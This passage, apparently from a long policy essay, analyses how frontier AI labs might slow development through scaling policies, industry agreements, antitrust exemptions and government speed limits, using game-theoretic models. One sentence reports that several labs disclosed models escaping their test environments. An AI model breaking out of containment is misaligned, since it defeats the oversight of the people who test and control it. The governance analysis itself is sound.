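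The mechanism should also work better for practices that don't slow a lab down. A rival can copy a filter against weapons research or a published risk report with moderate effort. To copy a slowdown, it would have to give up what it is competing for, and losing a few recruits is unlikely to persuade it to do that.

### What spread after 2023

Scaling policies are the best test case. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. In its review of the policy's first years, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Some companies also built filters similar to Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons.

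It is harder to say how much of this Anthropic caused, because governments were pushing in the same direction. Before the first international AI safety summit, in November 2023, Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks by the third summit, in Paris. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. The governments' deadline explains that timing better than recruits' preferences do. Anthropic may still have made it easier for governments to ask for the promise, because it had shown that a company could write such a policy and stay in business.

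The frameworks also influenced the law. Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union, and Anthropic counts this as one of the policy's successes. Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade companies and governments to act together, but its tests could not settle whether models had crossed the thresholds. Biology was the clearest case. Models passed most of the quick tests, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were out before those studies ended. Anthropic could justify its own precautions with this evidence, but it could not make a strong case for asking others to take them too.

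Most of the policies let the company decide whether its own safeguards were good enough. But OpenAI's framework seems to have slowed the company down, since it reportedly required the restrictions on Astra in August 2026. If Anthropic's example helped produce that framework, Anthropic may have slowed OpenAI more this way than it ever slowed itself under its own pledge. However, OpenAI might have paused after its July accident even without a written policy.

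Weakening may also have spread. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind published its competitor clause the following February, and OpenAI published its own in April. A year later, Anthropic's new policy resembled Google DeepMind's. This order of events is consistent with companies copying each other's exceptions, but also with each responding independently to the same competition, and no evidence settles which happened.

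The practice of writing and publishing a policy, then, spread more clearly than the willingness to stop. By February 2026 Anthropic, which had started the movement, had dropped its own promise to stop. It said its existing safeguards were manageable, but it feared that a company acting alone might be unable to provide the protections needed for more dangerous models.

### Pulling the others up and pulling them along

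Amodei writes that the race to the top works better from first place, even though a leader also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects to the whole strategy because Anthropic, by racing toward both superintelligence and higher safety standards, encourages others to do both. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the gain in safety standards doesn't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence.

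He also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic does not have to be first to have influence. To justify leading, it would need to show that the extra influence is worth the extra speed it adds to the field, and nobody has measured either.

Some of a lab's channels of influence depend more on its rank than others. Anyone can use a published safety method, whatever the inventing lab's rank. Recruits and customers probably care more about rank, since they want to work with good models. But they compare several companies, so a lab a few months behind could still attract many of them, though one that had stopped for years probably could not. The premise that a lab loses influence by falling behind is therefore much stronger against a long stop than against a slowdown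 that leaves the lab in second or third place.

### Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026 Bengio asked people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks their work does too little to slow the race, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main aim of releasing the next model. He writes that outside organisations such as LawZero lack time and people.

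The obvious reply is that if careful researchers leave, less careful ones will replace them, and the lab will become more dangerous without slowing down. This is the argument against a lab stopping alone, applied to one person. Its strength depends on how much influence a safety researcher has inside the lab. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September, described to *Time* an atmosphere close to resignation, in which people accept that the race is happening and try to do their own part as safely as possible. Staff in that position may improve a model's safeguards, but they are not influencing how fast the company builds the next model.

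A researcher who leaves can still have influence. Benton went to METR because he believes the public will not support restraint while it cannot see what the companies are doing. Amodei's account of recruits also suggests that departures could influence companies. If companies pay attention when candidates explain why they chose a competitor, they should also pay attention when valued employees explain why they are leaving. A few resignations with clear reasons might be enough. A general exodus would be riskier, because few people who wanted to act on those reasons would remain at the company.

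### Between full speed and a full stop

Some of the argument's premises do not apply to a lab that slows down instead of stopping unconditionally. If it slows only as much as its lead allows, it does not let a less careful rival take first place or lose its research and influence. The premise that other labs will carry on still applies, so the main benefit will be that one lab's models are safer.

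The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a form of partial restraint, which Willison (2026) quoted in June. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but would let everyone else use it. Howard claimed that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. That isn't quite right, since the leader could continue its research with older models, and a rival could use the best model to build a better one. The frontier would then have advanced, and the rule would apply to the rival instead.

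Howard wants to spread AI's power more widely, not to slow AI down, and he meant to show what a leading lab would do if it took its own warnings seriously. His rule removes the fear of losing the lead because the purpose of his plan is to let others catch up. Anyone who believes it matters who leads will see this as the plan's main defect, because the least careful labs would get the same help as the rest. The wait that Anthropic adopted in November applies Howard's restriction on the leader for 14 days at a time.

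A lab can also decide to stop at a fixed level of danger, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's 2023 pledge came close to this. Such a lab accepts that others may overtake it and that it will then lose influence, but it rejects the idea that its own leadership is still safer at that point. If its next model would be as dangerous as a careless rival's, then $a$ equals $b$ in the formula above, and any chance that stopping would influence the others is enough to justify it.

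Such a stop can reduce the danger even if nobody follows. Suppose two labs are each about to build a system with an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they create a 19 percent risk. If one stops, the risk falls to 10 percent. The benefit would be smaller if the rival's system became more dangerous as a result, or if the stopped lab's system could have protected people from it. The lab must also recognise the danger level when it reaches it, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's tests suggest that it might not.

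Finally, a lab can pledge to stop if certain rivals do. The argument against stopping alone assumes that rivals carry on, so a less careful lab could take the lead and the careful one would lose influence. This doesn't apply if the pledge covers every lab that could take the lead, because the careful lab stops only when they do. But the pledge has no effect until the others act.

The usefulness of such a pledge depends on which rivals it covers. Anthropic's June statement referred to developers "at or near the frontier" without naming any. If it had named OpenAI and Google DeepMind, everyone could have seen when Anthropic was due to pause, and the two companies would have known that they could trigger that pause by themselves. But labs that were not on the list could still have carried on. Adding more labs to the list makes the pledge safer to keep but also makes it less likely that the lab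 will ever have to pause.

By December, Amodei supported a pause only if it was global and verifiable and included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He called the chances of this "very low" but said that "we should try", as International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reported. In his essay, Bengio describes an earlier proposal of this kind, the United States' 1946 plan to place atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because, by his account, neither side would leave the race first.

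## Agreements among rival companies

A pledge to stop if rivals stop has no effect until the rivals make a matching pledge, so the labs would have to reach an agreement. They could agree on safety practices, such as which tests to run before releasing a model. They could agree to share findings about safety or about how to build stronger models. Or they could agree on speed, for example by capping the share of compute that goes to capability research.

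An agreement among rival companies paces the whole field only if it limits how fast they develop models. A lab can follow a strict testing standard and still develop its next model as fast as its chips allow. Agreements about safety practices and safety findings are much easier to reach, and several already exist. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that funds outside safety research and lets members exchange information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that few details of this exchange are public. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models.

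### What an agreement has to change

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that a company is more willing to cooperate with its rivals instead of racing to the bottom if it trusts them to cooperate too, gains a lot when everyone cooperates, loses little if it cooperates alone, gains little by cheating, and does badly if everyone cheats.

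These five conditions match the five quantities in a game between two labs. Let $q$ be the chance that the other lab slows down. Let a lab's payoff be $C$ if both slow down, $E$ if it slows down alone, $A$ if it races alone and $R$ if both race. Slowing down is the better choice when

$$q\,(C-A) > (1-q)\,(R-E)$$

In the earlier stag hunt, $C$ was 3, $A$ was 2.5, $R$ was 1.5 and $E$ was 1, so a lab had to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would also slow down. Suppose an agreement brings in inspectors who catch cheating early, which lowers $A$ to 2. The threshold then falls to about 33 percent. If the lab may also speed up again as soon as the inspectors catch a rival cheating, $E$ might rise to 1.25, which would lower the threshold to 20 percent.

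In a prisoner's dilemma, $A$ is larger than $C$, so no amount of trust is enough, and an agreement must include a penalty large enough to make cheating unprofitable. This helps explain why, as Fortune (2026) reported in July, the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

### Four endorsements in one day

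*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of four competing labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday, September 12, 2026. Amodei published his essay at 10:00 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier. In the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

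Only Amodei made a specific commitment about oversight, which was to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic. He also explained that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That decision may have cost the company money, but it did not limit research. Musk and Hassabis made no commitments for their companies. None of the four named a speed, a starting date or a test that outsiders could use to check whether a lab had slowed down.

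Such statements are useful if they make each lab more confident that the others would cooperate. But a lab planning to race could easily make them too. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the whole thing was an election stunt or an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

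### The White House accord

Seventeen days later, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Amodei and Musk signed for their own companies, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, who heads the chip designer Nvidia, also signed. The accord therefore covers all five frontier labs on Epoch AI's list.

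Each company undertakes to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, both during training and in use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
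3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The words about hacking reflect the year's accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models escaped their test environments.

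The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. It makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely" (quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). This principle fits audits better than a joint limit on speed. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but they didn't say when.

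Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

### What the accord does in Gan's model

Gan applied the model of three racing labs to the accord and concluded that it would not slow the race. Each lab still chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research and gains as much as before from arriving early, so racing labs still choose half. The accord can reduce the danger only by getting labs to do more or better safety work.

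To see how far that could go, Gan raised every lab's safety share and calculated how the labs would respond:

| Safety share at every lab | Research share when labs race | Chance of catastrophe when labs race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In the model, putting five times as much compute into safety makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns. If the labs had kept their research share at 50 percent, Gan's other figures imply that the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 46 percent. But when less danger remains, another month of delay reduces it by less, so the labs speed up, which undoes about 8 of the 29 percentage points of risk reduction.

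A limit on speed reduces the risk far more in this scenario. Under a common limit, the chance of catastrophe is below 6 percent even if the labs put only 5 percent of their compute into safety. Raising that share to 25 percent lowers the chance by less than two more percentage points.

The race in the bottom row is more extreme than a real one could be. Labs that put a quarter of their compute into safety and three quarters into capability research have nothing left for customers. The model allows this because it ignores current revenue, which real labs need to pay for their chips. Real labs would probably speed up less, so extra safety work might help more than the table suggests.

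Gan also doesn't model the audits. An auditor who finds a particular model dangerous may persuade the company to shut it down, which could prevent a disaster that more general safety research would have missed. If the labs later agreed on how fast to go, they would also need inspectors, and the accord's auditors would already be working with them. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish what auditors find, so rivals might learn nothing about each other's speed.

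### If every lab published its discoveries at once

In theory, an agreement to share findings could slow the race without setting any limit on speed. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish all their capability findings slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. They work from one shared frontier, which advances according to their average research share, $z$.

Suppose one of $N$ labs does a little more research. The shared frontier moves forward, and every lab arrives earlier by the same amount, so nobody's chance of winning the prize changes. The effect on that lab's payoff, measured in logarithms, is

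$$\frac{1}{N}\left[-H'(z) + r\,\tau(z)\right]$$

Here $H'(z)$ is the cumulative hazard that extra research adds, $\tau(z)$ is the number of months it saves, and $r$ is the value to the lab of each month saved. The lab's effort has only $1/N$ of its usual effect on both the danger and the arrival date, so the factor cancels when the lab weighs one against the other. The lab stops adding research when the hazard per month saved equals $r$, the same condition as under a common rule.

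Economists usually worry that companies will do too little research if rivals can copy it immediately, which is partly why governments grant patents. In Gan's model, the same lack of reward slows the labs down. Their average research share falls to 0.06 percent, compared with 0.33 percent if speed no longer affected the prize but each lab kept its findings private.

Real publication falls well short of this. A lab that publishes late has a head start until it does. By Gan's formula for the contest, a three-month head start raises a lab's chance of beating two otherwise equal rivals from 33 to about 39 percent. Labs would also be tempted to withhold their best ideas, and it is hard to catch a company hiding a discovery nobody else knows about. Foreign developers could read everything too, which would shrink the American lead. The model also leaves out possible misuse, such as criminals using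 published methods to build stronger AI systems.

Sharing only safety findings avoids most of these problems. It is a good idea for other reasons, but each lab would still gain by arriving first.

### Pausing together after a failed test

Labs could also agree to test their models for dangerous capabilities and slow down only when a model fails, as Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). That model's developer would pause certain research and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would all then study the capability and prepare safeguards, and resume once they reached agreed safety thresholds.

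Alaga and Schuett described four ways to get AI developers to pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or have a single auditor test all their models and pause if any model failed. Alternatively, a law could require the tests and the pauses.

If OpenAI and its rivals had signed up to the scheme before OpenAI's pause over Astra in August 2026, the rivals would have had to stop work on similar cyber capabilities too. OpenAI would then have lost little ground by reporting the problem. Labs in such an agreement would have less reason to hide bad results.

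The scheme could also go wrong because labs would have competing interests in the test results. A lab that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test because the leader would have to stop too, while a leader close to finishing a model would have a reason to dispute the result. Labs would therefore need tests with clear results, and Anthropic's experience with biology tests shows how hard those can be to design.

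### Why rivals may not be allowed to slow down together

Alaga and Schuett singled out competition law (antitrust law in the United States) as an obstacle to their scheme. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that American courts generally condemn some agreements outright, including direct limits on prices or output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

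A pact to slow research might count as a limit on output, since the labs compete to produce better models. The Justice Department objected to this kind of pact in 1969, when it accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The companies settled the case.

The labs would have a better reason for delay than the carmakers did, but this might not help them in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

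The September endorsements quickly led to a lawsuit. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on September 18. They claim that the companies agreed, largely on September 12, to slow down, and that this would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

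The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement, not just that four executives publicly shared an opinion. They may also struggle to show harm, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage further talks. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust action, well founded or not, may deter useful cooperation.

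### Safety standards

Companies have more freedom to agree on safety standards. If all the labs adopt the same test, each can still pass it as quickly as possible and compete on everything else. Customers may also benefit from knowing which products have passed. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies the rule of reason to qualifying work on standards and joint research. But a law firm that Gan cites says the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

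A standard can be hard to tell apart from an agreement to slow down. Requiring every model to pass a two-week test looks like a standard, but requiring every lab to wait a year between models looks like a limit on output, even if the companies call that year a testing period.

In 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI. It could slow an unprepared lab if customers or governments required models to meet its standards, because a failed test would then delay a release. But a lab that passed could continue at full speed, so the standards would not be a substitute for a common rule on pace.

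### Guidance, waivers and exemptions

Several remedies would give companies more legal certainty. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether labs that coordinated a slowdown for safety should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge their plan. Labs could submit a detailed scheme for coordinated pausing and learn the department's view before signing an agreement. The letter wouldn't protect them completely, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

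The experts disagreed about how much the agencies could approve. One thought ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it and the agencies lack the expertise. A third thought a standards organisation could be a solution under existing law. There was also a warning that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

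Amodei asked for more than guidance but less than a full exemption. He wanted the government to mediate talks between labs, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to start giving the public more confidence. He is right about evaluators and safety tests, which a company can introduce alone, but a joint limit on speed would still carry legal risk.

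According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration implied in its reply that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they propose a way to structure safety talks.

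These critics have a point, because companies allowed to agree to slow research could use the same meetings to delay cheaper products or make it harder for new companies to compete. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting an antitrust exemption to one kind of agreement and requiring a government official to attend every meeting. It could also set the pace of research by law, so that the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

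### Nuclear operators and chemical makers

Other industries have tried to police themselves, and the results have varied widely. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of it *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

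INPO sends teams of experienced inspectors into every plant and grades what they find. In the system Rees describes, the heads of the companies saw each other's grades at a private meeting, so a badly run plant embarrassed its chief executive in front of his peers. Bad grades could also raise a plant's insurance costs. INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can shut a reactor down. The commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's top executives left.

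The chemical industry started the Responsible Care programme after a 1984 leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American trade association made its members adopt codes of good practice, but for years it neither had outsiders check what they did nor punished those who did little. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join, and that members then improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

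This suggests that a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without meeting its standards. It doesn't prove that joining made companies worse, since those that joined may have differed in other ways. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. The association later required members to get certification from outside auditors.

The White House accord includes outside auditors from the beginning, which the early chemical programme did not. It also has only six signatories, who can monitor each other more easily than the members of a large trade association. But like the chemical programme, it has no penalties, and no agency with powers like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's backs it.

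AI labs also compete much more directly than nuclear operators did. In INPO's early years, most American power companies had a local monopoly, so a company that spent more time on safety didn't lose customers to a neighboring one. INPO's members could share good methods without helping a rival. Their agreement covered only how to run plants safely, not how fast to develop their main product. INPO is therefore encouraging evidence for agreements on safety practices, but it offers little evidence about whether labs could keep an agreement on speed.

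### Karpf's objection

Karpf thinks the AI industry should not set its own pace. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic and that the company could change the plan whenever it became inconvenient. Like Gyges, he rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who are backed by the threat of heavy government fines.

Karpf expects that evaluators whom a company invites will gradually come to serve its interests. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects evaluators who do similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay to eventually apply for those jobs. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, he argues, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy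 company collapsed in 2001.

INPO's record suggests that inspectors from inside an industry can be strict, so capture is not inevitable. But INPO worked alongside a government agency that could close plants, which supports Karpf's main point that public authority is needed. Rules about who pays evaluators and how soon they may join a lab would answer part of his objection, but they would not give evaluators the power to stop a company that ignored them.

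Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Such enforcement would not require the companies' agreement. It would work best against ordinary harms, because a company has less reason to fear liability for a catastrophe so large that it could never pay for the damage.

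## Speed limits set by governments

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would make frontier labs wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He chose 14 days for Anthropic acting alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributed the difference to the pressure on labs to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. A 90-day wait puts a lab at much less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to wait too.

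Unlike a company's promise, a law can bind labs that would never have volunteered to slow down. It can also give inspectors the right to see a lab's records, and the lab's managers can't repeal it when it becomes inconvenient.

A law can also remove the advantage of speeding up while other labs hold back. In Gan's model of three labs, a lab that returns to full speed while the others keep to the best common pace raises its expected payoff by about 40 percent. A penalty deters this only if its size times the chance of getting caught is larger than that gain. If inspectors catch half of all violators, the penalty must exceed about 80 percent of the payoff the lab could expect from obeying. A regulator that can halt a forbidden training run early could use smaller penalties, because the violator would gain little or no lead.

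Most existing AI laws regulate safety practices but don't limit the speed of development. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that regulating safety and limiting speed are separate choices. Someone may want strict safety tests without a speed limit, or may want a slower field, even without strict tests, so that legislators and network defenders have time to react.

### Laws about safety practice

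Three American states have passed laws for large frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

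Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

A lab can obey all three laws without slowing down. Anthropic supported them, and Amodei explains in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company had asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Under his proposal, outside testers would examine large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could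 speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but a lab whose model passed could continue without slowing down.

Tort liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes to others, changes a lab's incentives instead of dictating its procedures. If a lab's haste adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost other people $100 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion. The lab can ignore that loss if it would never have to pay, but it has a reason to slow down if it would have to pay in full. The incentive weakens for the largest disasters because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $2 trillion that caused $50 trillion in damage could lose at most 4 percent of that amount.

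Liability also usually depends on fault. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed an AI law. A court would ask whether the lab was careful with the model that caused the harm, and would be much less likely to ask whether the lab's pace had pushed its rivals to hurry. Amodei therefore wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability isn't enough on its own. Both also want states to remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas.

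### Control of releases in 2026

The US government began to control the release of frontier models in 2026 without a new law. An executive order in June disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

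The government slowed releases, but there is little sign that it slowed development. None of the reported measures limited training or capability research. Anthropic's withdrawal lasted 19 days, which is too short to show up in METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

These events show that the government can act against a single model within days, but they also show the drawback of acting without published rules. In November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials would not disclose how the testing framework worked, so outsiders could not judge whether the government was treating companies alike.

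### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
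5. The law paces the frontier as a whole.

The first three concern safety practice. But Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's training, internal use and commercial release when it presents an unacceptable risk. His June proposal focused on blocking deployment. The change matters because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this power but doubts that anyone can use it without making contested judgements, because the science of assessing such risks is so young. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. A good process can make officials explain their decisions, but they would still be relying on that young science.

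Amodei and Lifland disagree about how to control the pace of frontier AI development. Amodei is more hopeful about blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, prefers limiting the computing power used for capability research.

### Minimum shares of computing power

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* appeared a week after the employees' statement. It offers four options for American law: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute reserved for customers and safety research, a delay before new models may be used to help with AI research, and a limit on assessed risk.

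A pause is the simplest speed limit to order. The government could require labs to use all their compute to serve outside customers. But a lab that saw the pause coming could generate training data in advance, and its staff could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. The models already in use would remain dangerous. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

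The next option would reserve, for example, at least 70 percent of a lab's compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. Some safety research also helps to build stronger models, and the AI Futures Project counts this as another 5 percent. Gan's formula for arrival dates shows roughly how much time different shares would gain on the way to AI that surpasses human scientists:

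| Share of compute in capability research | First half of the climb | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (full speed) | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18.0 months |
| 15% | 21.9 months | 3.5 months | 25.4 months |
| 10% | 24.5 months | 3.7 months | 28.2 months |
| 5% | 29.2 months | 4.0 months | 33.1 months |

Even the strictest of these limits adds only about one month to the second half of the climb, where Gan places three quarters of the danger. By then the lab has so many chips that 5 percent of them still provide a lot of compute. The AI Futures Project also criticizes fixed shares because they add most of their time while models are still fairly weak. Safety researchers can use the extra early months to prepare, but a regulator who wants to slow the later stages would have to tighten the limit as compute grows.

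A lab could get around a minimum for safety compute by calling its capability research safety research. Since regulators would struggle to tell the two apart, the AI Futures Project would require labs to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. But labs might keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent and raising it once the publication rules work.

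A lab could also cheat on the customer share by having a friendly company use its models to produce training data and then buying the data back. The proposal would therefore stop labs from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do with their models.

A more general problem, which Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, is that a lab can evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Auditors would first need a complete account of what every chip is doing. In Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), each company keeps a database of its computing jobs, including who ran each one, on which model and for how many chip-hours. Dean and Larsen think this basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra checks could keep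 the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a lab with a 15 percent limit might be using 21 percent. By Gan's growth equation, it would then advance about 18 percent faster than the law intended.

Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the period of very rapid AI progress by about a year. The delay in the table is shorter, about seven months, partly because Gan's labs begin with half their compute in capability research, against 64 percent in Larsen and Dean's example.

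A government could also wait before dictating how labs divide their resources. The think tank IFP proposes setting danger thresholds for automated AI research and moving resources to customers or safety work only if labs cross them. This would not restrict labs if the danger never appears. But it depends on someone noticing the crossing in time, and Anthropic has admitted that it once noticed a significant acceleration in its own research only afterwards.

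A tax would be more flexible than a single fixed limit. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on research compute, along with a tax that rises as a lab approaches the cap. It also proposes a cap on individual training runs, in case a lab hides part of its research.

### Making new models wait

A waiting period lets a lab train a stronger model but bars the lab from using it for capability research until the period ends. This slows the lab only a little if models contribute little to its research, but a lot once they do most of the work.

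Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. Its six-week postponement of pre-training causes a delay of only two or three days in Lifland's model, because the rest of the research continues. These are medians from wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

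Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A lab could get around this by training ten slightly better models in a row, each too similar to the last to trigger a wait, and using each one without waiting. The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait, rather than with the model just before it.

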